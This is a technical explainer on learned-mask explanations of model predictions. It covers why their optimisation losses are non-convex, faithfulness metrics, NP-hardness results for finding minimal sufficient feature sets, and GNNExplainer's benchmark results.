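# Learned-mask explanations: non-convex objectives and whether gradient descent still finds faithful masks

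## What a learned mask is and what would make it faithful

A learned-mask explanation is a way of showing which parts of an input a machine-learning model relied on for one prediction. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a bird on a branch "robin" with 90% confidence. The label may rest on the bird's head, its red breast, the branch, or some combination of these. A mask is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each part of the input, giving how much of that part to keep. The parts can be pixels, words in a text, or links in a network of people or atoms. A program starts with an initial mask and adjusts it in small steps until the kept parts account for the prediction.

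Gradient descent takes small steps until no further small step improves the mask. That mask is not guaranteed to be the best one available, and even the mask that scores best on the objective may not describe the model accurately.

### The masked input and the two objectives

An image classifier needs a complete image, so removing a region means putting something else in its place. Write x for the original input, r for the replacement and m for the mask. The masked input is

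m·x + (1 − m)·r

worked out separately for each part. Where m is 1 the original stays, and where m is 0 only the replacement remains. A pixel of brightness 200 with a replacement of 100 and a mask value of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. A binary mask contains only 0s and 1s, while a soft mask may take any value in between. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered three replacements for images: a constant colour, random noise, and blur (for blur, the mask sets the strength of the blurring at each pixel instead of mixing two images). The formula has become common notation, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use it for masked inputs in general.

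Fong and Vedaldi also set out the two objectives that most later methods follow. Let f stand for the model's confidence in the label, and let λ be a positive number that sets the price of size. The preservation objective looks for a small kept part on which the model still gives its prediction:

minimise −f(m·x + (1 − m)·r) + λ · (sum of the entries of m)

The deletion objective looks for a small removed part without which the prediction fails:

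minimise f(m·x + (1 − m)·r) + λ · (sum of the entries of 1 − m)

The loss is the quantity to minimise. The table shows both losses for the robin photograph, which is divided into four regions. The confidences are invented, and λ = 0.1.

| Regions kept | Confidence in "robin" | Preservation loss | Deletion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, breast, branch, sky | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| head, breast, branch | 0.85 | −0.55 | 0.95 |
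| head, breast | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| head | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| breast, branch, sky | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| branch, sky | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| sky | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| none | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

Among these masks, the head and breast are the best region both to keep for preservation and to remove for deletion. But the best region can differ between the two objectives. In a photograph of two robins, keeping one bird may be enough to preserve the label, while deletion requires removing both.

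Many methods measure preservation as closeness to the original output rather than high confidence. *Start Smart* (Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn, 2025) describes a common form that uses random noise as the replacement and averages the difference between the two outputs over many draws. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses squared error on either the class probability or one of the model's internal representations of the image.

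### From subsets to soft masks

An input with n parts has 2ⁿ binary masks. With four regions there are 16, so a program can try them all. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 parts, and its number of binary masks has more than 15,000 digits, which is too many to try. Ranking the parts one at a time does not solve this problem, because the useful evidence can depend on interactions among regions (Gu, Wang and colleagues, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, 2026).

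The usual way out is to let the mask be soft. The loss then varies smoothly with each entry (for most networks, at almost every point), and gradient descent can lower it. In each round the program runs the model on the masked input, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each mask entry rose slightly. It then moves every entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) gives the update as

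new m = m − (step size) × (slope of the loss with respect to m)

With a step size of 0.1, a mask entry at 0.50 where the slope is −0.4 moves to 0.54. Each update changes only the mask, not the model's weights. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 updates per image. Trędowicz and colleagues ran 2,000 in their standard configuration, which took about 40 seconds per image on one graphics card.

The mask's entries must also stay between 0 and 1. Some programs adjust unrestricted numbers and pass them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs in that range. Trędowicz and colleagues instead make the numbers positive, rescale them to a shared budget and cut off anything above 1. A larger share for one pixel leaves less for the others. The final masks are close to binary without a separate rounding step.

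The final mask may contain many intermediate values, so a user who wants a definite set of parts has to either keep every entry above a threshold or keep the k highest entries. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, sets k to the average number of words that human annotators marked as evidence in the dataset. The model may behave differently on the resulting mask than it did on the soft one.

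Much of the debate about learned masks concerns graph neural networks (GNNs), which make predictions on graphs of nodes joined by edges. In a small friendship graph, similar to an illustration in *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), Ana has links to Ben, Cho and Dev, and Ben has a link to Eli. Each person starts with a list of numbers describing their interests. In every layer, each node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them, for instance by adding them up, and updates its own numbers. After two layers, Eli's interests have reached Ana through Ben. If the network now predicts that Ana will take up basketball, an edge mask assigns a number to each of the four links and multiplies the messages along that link by its number. An edge counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, so x is 1, r is 0, and the masked edge is m. A mask with 0.1 on Dev's link and 0.9 on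 the other three would attribute the prediction to Ben, Cho and Eli, who play ball games, and not to Dev, who sails. The loss in common use for GNNExplainer, as written out in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025), is the sum of the error in reproducing the prediction, a size penalty and an entropy penalty. The entropy penalty is zero when an entry is 0 or 1 and greatest at 0.5, so it pushes the mask towards a binary one.

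### Convex functions and local minima

Whether the downhill steps end at the best mask depends on the shape of the loss. If a mask has a single entry, we can plot the loss as a curve against that entry's value. The loss is convex if this curve never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. A convex curve, such as a bowl, may have a flat bottom, but it has no second, higher valley, so small enough downhill steps approach the lowest level from any starting point.

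Now suppose the curve has two valleys, one at m = 0.2 where the loss is 0.5 and one at m = 0.9 where the loss is 0.1, with a ridge at m = 0.5 where the loss is 0.7. A straight line between the two valley floors has a height of about 0.33 at m = 0.5, which is below the ridge, so the function is not convex. Gradient descent that starts at 0.4 with small steps moves down to 0.2 and stays there. That point is a local minimum because no small change in m lowers the loss, even though the loss is lower at 0.9. If gradient descent had started at 0.6, it would have reached 0.9.

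When a mask has two or more entries, its loss can also have saddle points, where the slope is zero in every direction but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass. Gradient descent can become very slow near a saddle point without having reached a minimum. Losses for neural networks are usually non-convex, partly because of the network and partly because of the penalties.

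### What faithfulness is

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's computation on this input depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and must leave something out, so a search for cases where it is unfaithful will nearly always find one. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

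Agreement with what a person would point to is a poor test of a mask's faithfulness. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. An explanation that marks the road is then correct, but it loses points when compared with a box someone has drawn around the car. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, since a person who could judge how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

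DeYoung and colleagues found that the more plausible of two explanations can be the less faithful one. On film reviews, they compared attention weights, which a network assigns to words as it processes them, with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention. On a fact-checking dataset, LIME did better on both measures, so the more plausible explanation can also be the more faithful one. Neither method learns a mask, but plausibility and faithfulness can also differ for a method that does.

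A mask with a low loss can still be unfaithful, because the loss measures the model's behaviour on the masked input, while the prediction to be explained was made on the original. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) treats its masks as faithful to the masked prediction by construction and tests separately whether they are faithful to the unmasked one. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden parts of the image. Trędowicz and colleagues caution that the regions their masks mark are sufficient only together with the distractor and blur that fill the rest of the image. A mask can also lower the loss by introducing misleading patterns. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the deletion mask left a pole intact and added sharp artefacts to the sky.

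### Four scores

There is no record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input and measuring how the model's confidence changes. They commonly use four scores, and the robin table has enough data to compute all of them.

Sufficiency is the confidence the classifier loses when it sees only the selected parts, and lower is better. For the head and breast it is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the selected parts are removed, and higher is better. Removing the head and breast leaves the branch and sky, so the score is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If the explanation had picked the branch and sky instead, sufficiency would be 0.70 and comprehensiveness 0.10. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident on the selection alone than on the full input. Both scores depend on how much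 the selection contains, so researchers average them over several sizes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), for example, computes sufficiency with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words kept.

Insertion and deletion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for images, use the whole ranking. Suppose the ranking is head, breast, branch, sky. For the deletion score one removes the regions in that order, and the confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The area under this curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, is about 0.33, and lower is better. For the insertion score one starts from the blank image and adds the regions in the same order, which gives 0.05, 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, an area of about 0.66, where higher is better. Trędowicz and colleagues report 0.822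 for insertion and 0.257 for deletion on one image classifier. (In another of their tests they remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, and there a high area is the good result.)

The two areas can favour different methods. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, and deletion is more trustworthy because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier may label an oval patch of image on a plain background as a balloon, so they chose a blurred background for insertion to make this less likely.

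All four scores share a weakness with the losses because they rely on masked inputs, which are often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Hase and colleagues argue that the model's response to such inputs partly reflects accidents such as its random starting weights. Sufficiency is also nearly the same as the preservation loss, but with a binary mask of fixed size, so a method that minimises that loss has an advantage on sufficiency whether or not its masks are faithful.

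Researchers who accept that the loss is non-convex draw three different conclusions about learned masks. The first is that gradient descent does well enough. Ying and colleagues report that it "often leads to a local minimum corresponding to high-quality explanations". The second is that poor local optima spoil the result. This would fit the report by Uendes and colleagues that the starting mask affects the final value reached, and the finding by Hase and colleagues that only one of the methods they compared, a parallel local search, consistently beat random search. The third is that the problem lies in the objective, not the optimiser. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) traces bad explanations to a loss that uses only the prediction as its guide.

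## Why the loss is non-convex

Not every learned-mask loss is non-convex. Suppose the model's score for its label is a weighted sum of the mask entries, w·m = w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ, and a sigmoid σ turns the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. A GNN with one linear layer behaves this way, because a node's score has one term per neighbour and the mask multiplies each term. Take as the loss

L(m) = −log σ(w·m) + λ · (m₁ + … + mₙ)

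The curvature (second derivative) of −log σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is positive for every z, so −log σ(z) is convex. A convex function of a weighted sum is also convex in the variables being summed, and the size penalty is linear, so it adds no curvature. The whole loss is therefore convex, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the best mask from any starting point.

With weights 3, 1 and −2 and λ = 0.1, the best mask is (1, 0, 0), with a loss of 0.149. The mask drops the third part because it counts against the label. The second part supports the label, but the confidence is already 0.95 with the first part alone. Raising m₂ would then reduce the first term of the loss at a rate of only 0.047, while increasing the size penalty at a rate of 0.1. Without a penalty, the best mask keeps exactly the parts that raise the score. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove this for GNNExplainer's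 objective on a GNN with one linear layer in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*.

### Where the curvature turns negative

The choice of loss can make the objective non-convex even when the score is linear in the mask. This happens if the loss uses the confidence itself, −σ(w·m), instead of its logarithm, because the sigmoid curves upwards for negative scores and downwards for positive ones. With a single part, a score of 10m − 5 and a size penalty of 0.1, this loss has one minimum at m = 0, with value −0.007, and another near m = 0.96, with value −0.894. Gradient descent from any start below about 0.04 ends at 0. With the logarithm, the slope at m = 0 is about −9.8, so gradient descent moves m away from 0.

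Some losses avoid this by using the raw score, before the network converts it to a probability, as Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) usually do in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*. They add two convex penalties, one on the amount removed and one on differences between neighbouring pixels. If the network were linear in the mask, the whole objective would be convex, so any non-convexity comes from the network. They describe this non-convexity as strong and report that it sometimes traps mask optimisation in a bad local optimum.

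A network's score is not linear in the mask, mainly because of the network's non-linear layers. A common unit outputs max(0, z), which is zero unless its input z is positive. Suppose such a unit computes h = max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) and the score is 10h − 5. With the logarithmic loss and a size penalty of 0.1, the total is 5.01 at (0, 0) and 0.21 at (1, 1). Halfway between them it is 5.11, which is above the 2.61 on the straight line joining the two ends, so the loss is not convex. If gradient descent starts at (0.4, 0.4), the unit is inactive, so only the size penalty contributes to the gradient, and it moves the mask to (0, 0). He and colleagues note the same difficulty in GNNs, where the gradient vanishes at an inactive unit and so carries no information about the effect an edge would have if the unit were active.

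The score of a GNN with several layers can be non-convex in the mask even if every layer is linear. In the friendship graph, Eli's message reaches Ana through Ben, and the mask scales it on both links, so Eli's contribution to Ana's score is a constant times the product of two mask entries. More generally, He and colleagues write the score of a linear GNN as a sum over paths, where each path contributes a fixed number times the product of the edge weights along it. If one mask entry covers both directions of a link, a message from Ana to Ben and back is scaled by the square of that entry.

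The product of two entries is convex along some lines and concave along others. From (0, 0) to (1, 1) it equals t², which is convex, and from (1, 0) to (0, 1) it equals t(1 − t), which is concave. The slope with respect to each entry is proportional to the other entry, so at (0, 0) both slopes are zero and neither link appears to matter. Giving every link a separate entry in each layer helps only partly. Each path crosses a layer once, so the score is linear in one layer's entries when the other layers' entries are fixed. The logarithmic loss is then convex in each layer's entries separately, but not in all the entries together.

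GNNExplainer's entropy penalty is non-convex by design. For a mask entry m, the penalty is −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m). Its curvature is −1/(m(1 − m)), which is −4 at m = 0.5 and more negative everywhere else. The effect on the loss depends on the penalty's weight. In the form that He and colleagues analyse, the penalty is averaged over the edges, so its curvature is divided by the number of edges. With the default weight of 1 in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, the curvature at m = 0.5 is −1 for a graph with four edges and −0.004 for a graph with a thousand. In the convex example, the prediction term's curvature along an entry with weight w is at most w²/4. In the four-edge graph, any entry with |w| < 2 therefore has negative total curvature over its whole range.

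As a mask entry approaches 0 or 1, the slope of the entropy penalty grows without limit, however small the penalty's weight, whereas the slope of the prediction term usually stays bounded. When it does, the penalty outweighs the prediction term near 0 and 1, so all 2ⁿ binary masks are local minima of the combined loss. Most of these minima are a minor concern because they attract only masks that are already extremely close to them. Suppose the other terms pull an entry towards 1 with a slope of −1. In the four-edge graph, the entropy penalty can hold the entry at 0 only if the entry is already below about 0.018. In the thousand-edge graph, the entry would have to be below e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish from 0.

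Common implementations of GNNExplainer start the mask entries at random around 0.5, where the entropy penalty is flat. As He and colleagues point out, the penalty's early effect therefore depends on the first step, which the prediction error and the size penalty determine. If that step lowers an entry, the entropy penalty then pushes it further down. This only speeds up the fall if the other terms keep pushing the same way, but it can hold the entry on the wrong side of 0.5 if they later reverse. In the four-edge graph, the entropy penalty pushes an entry that has fallen to 0.3 down with a strength of 0.21, so a weaker upward push from the other terms cannot bring it back.

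### What the sigmoid changes

When a program adjusts an unrestricted number t for each part and sets m = σ(t), one might expect the curve of the sigmoid to add local minima. Inside the box of allowed masks it does not. By the chain rule,

slope with respect to t = m(1 − m) × (slope with respect to m)

and m(1 − m) is positive whenever m lies strictly between 0 and 1. The slope in t is zero exactly where the slope in m is zero.

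Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, give general conditions for such changes of variable. Local minima correspond for every continuous loss exactly when the map takes a neighbourhood of each point to a neighbourhood of its image. Points of zero slope correspond for every differentiable loss exactly when small changes in the new variables can move the old ones in every available direction. The sigmoid meets both conditions inside the box, but squaring fails the second at y = 0. With m = y², the slope in y is 2y times the slope in m, so it is zero at y = 0 even if raising m would improve the loss. Levin and colleagues find the same problem when they use squares to represent lists of probabilities, because points of zero slope correspond only where no entry is zero.

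The sigmoid slows the search when m is near 0 or 1. The slope with respect to t contains the factor m(1 − m), and the resulting step in t changes m by m(1 − m) times that step, so the movement of m is proportional to (m(1 − m))². This squared factor is 0.0625 at m = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at m = 0.01, so for the same slope in m, an entry at 0.01 moves about 640 times more slowly. (Optimisers that rescale each slope by its recent size, such as Adam, remove roughly one of the two factors.) An entry that drops to 0.01 early on may still be there when training stops, even if the loss would be lower at 1. It then looks stuck in a local minimum, although longer training would free it. The sigmoid also cannot reach 0 or 1 at any finite t, so the search can only approach a minimum on the edge of the box.

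### When either part suffices

Two simple example losses show how non-convexity can affect an explanation. Both use a size penalty of 0.1, and their error term is the squared difference between the prediction and a target of 1.

Suppose a photograph shows two robins, and either is enough for the label. Let the model's output be 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂), which is 1 as soon as one entry is 1. The loss is

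L = (1 − m₁)²(1 − m₂)² + 0.1(m₁ + m₂)

If m₂ = 0, the loss is (1 − m₁)² + 0.1m₁, which is lowest at m₁ = 0.95, where it equals 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975. Raising m₂ from 0 would increase the loss, because the squared term would fall at a rate of only 0.005 while the penalty would rise at 0.1. So (0.95, 0) is a local minimum, and by symmetry (0, 0.95) is another with the same loss. Each is a good explanation that marks one bird.

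A program that starts at (0.5, 0.5) finds neither. The two slopes are equal there, so both entries rise by the same amount until 2(1 − m)³ = 0.1. This happens at about (0.63, 0.63), a saddle point where the loss is 0.145. The loss rises if both entries move the same way, with curvature 0.81, and falls if one goes up while the other goes down, with curvature −0.27. Thresholding at 0.5 then keeps both robins. The resulting mask (1, 1) has a loss of 0.2, twice that of (1, 0), and a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the model needed both robins, when one is enough.

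Random starting values break the tie, but the program may stop before the mask reaches a minimum. If the entries start at 0.5005 and 0.4995 and the step size is 0.1, the gap between them grows by 5% in the first update and by less than 3% per update near the saddle. After 100 updates, the gap is still only about 0.02 and both entries are above 0.6, so stopping there would give a misleading mask. A few hundred more updates would take the mask to one of the minima and give a good one.

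### When both parts are needed

Now suppose the model recognises the bird only if it sees both the head and the breast, so that its output is m₁m₂. The loss is

L = (1 − m₁m₂)² + 0.1(m₁ + m₂)

The path from Eli to Ana has this form, as do some structural patterns in graphs. For example, Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which an edge matters only when another path closes a cycle with it.

At (0, 0) the loss is 1. Raising either entry alone leaves the product at 0 and adds to the penalty, and raising both slightly adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss. So (0, 0) is a local minimum, but a bad one because the explanation is empty. A good minimum lies near (0.97, 0.97), with a loss of 0.197. If both entries start at the same value, gradient descent ends in the bad minimum when that value is below about 0.05 and in the good one when it is higher, so starting both at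 0.5 is safe.

Gradient descent is more likely to drop needed parts when the model needs more of them at once. With the same penalty and equal starts, the starting value below which it drops every part is about 0.22 for three parts, 0.37 for four, 0.48 for five and 0.55 for six. A program that starts every entry at 0.5 therefore loses all six parts and finishes with a loss of 1, although keeping them all would give 0.6. The product of six entries at 0.5 is only 1/64, so at the start, raising any single entry adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error.

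The logarithmic loss makes this failure much rarer. If the confidence is 0.05 + 0.95·m₁m₂, so that the blank image still gets 5%, the mask (0, 0) remains a local minimum under −log(confidence), but the dividing value for two parts falls from 0.05 to about 0.005. If the confidence were exactly m₁m₂, the loss would be convex, because it would equal −log m₁ − log m₂ plus the penalty. In the robin example, however, the logarithmic loss still has two separate minima, and the saddle point moves to about (0.90, 0.90).

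### The Jensen step in GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer derives its soft mask with an argument that explicitly mentions convexity. Let h(G) be the model's uncertainty about the prediction when given only the subgraph G. Ying and colleagues treat the subgraph as random and look for the distribution that minimises the average of h(G) (their equation 3). Computing this average exactly would require running the network on every possible subgraph, so in equation 4 they replace it with the value of h at the average subgraph, in which each edge is weighted by its probability of being present. This takes a single run, and the edge probabilities become the mask.

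To connect the two they cite Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to its value at the average. They write that under an assumption of convexity it gives an "upper bound", and add that for neural networks the assumption does not hold. The direction is also wrong. For a convex function, Jensen's inequality is

h(average subgraph) ≤ average of h(subgraph)

so equation 4 is a lower bound on equation 3. Take a single edge, present with probability 0.5, and let h(m) = (1 − m)², which is convex. The average of h over the two subgraphs is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while h at the average is 0.25. An upper bound requires a concave function, such as h(m) = 1 − m², whose value at the average is 0.75 against the same average of 0.5.

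The direction of the bound matters because the method minimises it. Lowering an upper bound limits how large the bounded quantity can be, but lowering a lower bound does not. Even for a convex network, then, a small value of equation 4 would not show that the random subgraphs preserve the prediction.

For any network, convex or not, the lowest value of equation 4 is never higher than the lowest value of equation 3. An average cannot be lower than its smallest member, so the best distribution in equation 3 puts all its probability on the best subgraph. That subgraph is also a permitted mask in equation 4, with the same loss. The minimum of equation 4 may be lower if some soft mask does better than every actual subgraph. In a GNN with one linear layer, the two minima are equal, and according to the analysis of He and colleagues, the same binary mask solves both equations. For deeper networks,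 the case for replacing equation 3 with equation 4 is empirical and rests on the quality of the explanations that Ying and colleagues obtained.

### The discrete problem underneath

Results from complexity theory make it very unlikely that these difficulties can be avoided with a convex soft loss that always leads to the best binary mask, because finding the smallest sufficient set of features is computationally hard.

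An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class of those for which they can check a proposed solution. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem.

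Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study classifiers with d binary inputs and a binary output, described as logical circuits. They fix the inputs in a set S at their actual values and draw the others uniformly at random. If the output stays the same with probability at least δ, they call S δ-relevant. Their first theorem shows that, for δ at least 1/2 and less than 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is complete for NP^PP, a class believed to be much harder than NP. The NP part comes from searching among sets, and the PP part comes from checking whether a given set preserves the output for a large enough share of the possible values of the other inputs.

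Sampling makes the check easier if one tolerates a margin. For example, 220 random completions are enough to distinguish a set that preserves the output 90% of the time from one that does so less than 80% of the time, with an error probability of at most one third. Finding a small set remains hard even with such a margin. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set size within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest unless P = NP. Returning all d inputs already guarantees a factor of d, so polynomial-time algorithms can't guarantee much better in the worst case.

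The proof starts from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. From the formula it builds a classifier in which fixing an input acts like setting a variable to true, and leaving the input random almost always acts like setting it to false. If a satisfying assignment exists, fixing a small set of inputs secures the output. If none exists, securing the output requires fixing nearly all of a long block of extra inputs. An algorithm that could tell, even roughly, whether a small set is enough or a large one is needed would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), a companion paper, restates the completeness and approximation results and treats the search for small relevant sets as a trade-off between their size and the error they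 cause.

Learned masks for images often use a fixed replacement, such as a blurred copy, so checking a set of features takes only one run of the network. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows that the search is hard even in this case. Its theorems cover networks built from max(0, z) units, with discrete or continuous inputs. A set counts as sufficient if the predicted label stays the same. In the table, n is the number of features and ε is any positive number.

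| What happens to the other features | Finding the smallest sufficient set | Approximating its size |
|---|---|---|
| They take fixed replacement values | NP-complete | NP-hard within a factor n^(1−ε) |
| They take random values | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard within a factor n^(1−ε) |
| They take any values near the original input | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard within a factor n^(1/2−ε) |

Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that involve deciding whether some candidate passes a test against every possible response. Here, the responses are all the ways of filling in the remaining features. Researchers also believe Σ₂ᴾ is harder than NP. The row for fixed replacements is the closest to the preservation objective. If some convex soft loss could be built and minimised in polynomial time, and rounding its minimum always gave the smallest sufficient set, then P would equal NP.

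A less ambitious aim is to find a set from which nothing more can be dropped, even if a smaller set exists elsewhere. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this is also hard when the explanation concerns one prediction and the set only has to preserve it with a given probability. For neural networks, with the other features drawn from a finite dataset, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds such a set unless P = NP. This is because fixing one more feature can lower the probability that the prediction is preserved. Suppose a model has two features, each with three equally likely values, and answers yes if both have the value 1 or neither does. For the input (1, 1), the answer is yes. The probability of yes is 5/9 with nothing fixed, 1/3 with one feature fixed, and 1 with both fixed. If the required probability is 0.5, a procedure that starts from both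 features and removes one at a time stops immediately, although the empty set meets the requirement.

Bassan and colleagues also show that the probability of preserving one prediction need not have consistently diminishing or consistently increasing returns as features are added, though either pattern would often make the search manageable. Returns diminish in the example with two robins, where the first part is enough to preserve the label and the second adds nothing. They increase in the example with the head and breast, where the label is preserved only once both parts are present. A network can contain both kinds of evidence. They also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest set within a factor that does not grow with the number of features n, even when the dataset has a single point. (A factor of n is always achievable, since keeping all n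 features is at most n times too many.) For a single set of features that works on average over all inputs, a greedy search can find a set that cannot be reduced further in polynomial time.

The hardness depends on interactions among features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) covers networks whose score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Its algorithm bounds how far each term can fall when its feature varies, sorts the features by that amount, and uses a binary search to find how many of the most damaging ones to fix. After the sorting, the number of formal checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and the result is provably a smallest sufficient set. This case is easy for the same reason as the convex loss at the start, because the contributions add up. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli,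 Elboher and colleagues, 2026) lets each term depend on several features and proves that the problem is then Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even if the number of features per term never exceeds some fixed constant. The problem becomes tractable again if the interactions are sparse enough, or if one accepts a stricter definition of sufficiency in which each term may fill in the missing features differently.

### What hardness means for one trained network

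These theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee for all networks of a given type as the number of features grows. The networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles, which a network trained on photographs may not contain. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that they analyse the worst case, and that people regularly solve non-linear optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. They report that their own heuristic, which works with a continuous version of the problem, was better than widely used alternatives at finding small relevant sets for image classifiers. Bassan, Eliav and Gur likewise note that their limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods.

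For a single network and image, the number of binary masks is finite, and if it is small enough, the hardness has no practical effect. An image divided into 20 regions has 1,048,576 binary masks. At a thousand runs per second, a program could try them all in about 18 minutes and compare the best one with the mask gradient descent found. Trying every mask is impossible with 50,176 separate pixels, but that alone does not show that gradient descent does badly in that case.

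Unless P = NP, the theorems rule out a general proof that gradient descent, or any other fast method, always comes close to the smallest sufficient set. A guarantee has to assume something about the network, such as additive scores or sparse interactions. Without a guarantee, a user with a fixed replacement can still check that a binary mask preserves the label by running the network once, but no fast test can determine, for every network, whether a smaller mask would also preserve it.

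## The case that gradient descent does well enough

Gradient descent may work well on the networks people actually train, even if the problem is hard in the worst case. Ying and colleagues report that although their loss is not convex, the local minima they reached often gave good explanations. On this view, a mask at a local minimum is good enough if the edges it keeps are the ones the model relies on, even if it is not the best mask.

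### Planted motifs

To test this, Ying and colleagues built four artificial datasets in which a node's label depends on a known pattern, or motif. For BA-Shapes, they took a random graph of 300 nodes, attached 80 five-node "houses" and added some random edges. They labelled each node as being at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. BA-Community joins two such graphs and gives the nodes numerical features. Tree-Cycles has 80 six-node rings attached to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid replaces the rings with three-by-three grids. On each dataset, they trained a GNN to at least 95% accuracy and then ran GNNExplainer for 100 to 300 updates per explanation.

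A good mask should give motif edges higher values than other edges. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge outranks a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with two baselines, one that ranks edges by the slope of the GNN's loss with respect to each edge and one that uses the attention weights of a separately trained network. GNNExplainer scored 17.1% higher on average and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset.

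These percentages are relative gains, and the underlying scores are easier to judge. *DEGREE* (2023), which proposes a rival method, lists the baselines' scores, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists GNNExplainer's scores.

| AUC | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.612 |
| Attention | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.824 | 0.667 |
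| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

The table reproduces both percentages: 0.875 is 43.0% above 0.612, and the eight relative gains average 17.1%. Against the better baseline on each dataset, the average gain is 13.1%, and on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles it is only about 5%. (*Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) gives the gradient baseline 0.667 on Tree-Grid, so one of the papers has probably swapped the two baselines there. The averages over both baselines stay the same.)

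A poor explanation can also have a high AUC. Suppose a graph has 100 edges, six of which form the ring. If a mask ranks six irrelevant edges first and the ring next, its top six edges are all wrong, but each ring edge still outranks 88 of the 94 others, so the AUC is 0.94. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) therefore recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the highest-ranked edges are correct. GNNExplainer scored up to 47 percentage points lower by that measure than by AUC.

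### What the motif scores leave open

Ying and colleagues did not measure how far the final loss was from the best one. An exhaustive search was infeasible, but they knew the motif, so they could have compared the learned mask's loss with that of the binary mask that keeps exactly the motif. A lower loss for the motif mask would have shown that gradient descent missed a better solution, while a higher one would have shown that the motif did not minimize the objective.

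The runs may not have reached even a local minimum. The paper's appendix gives a learning rate of 0.001 with the Adam optimiser, which typically moves each adjusted number by about the learning rate per update. After 300 updates, the number has shifted by about 0.3, enough to move the corresponding mask entry from 0.50 to 0.57. If these settings produced the published scores, the rankings reflect which way and how fast the entries first moved, and most entries were still far from 0 or 1.

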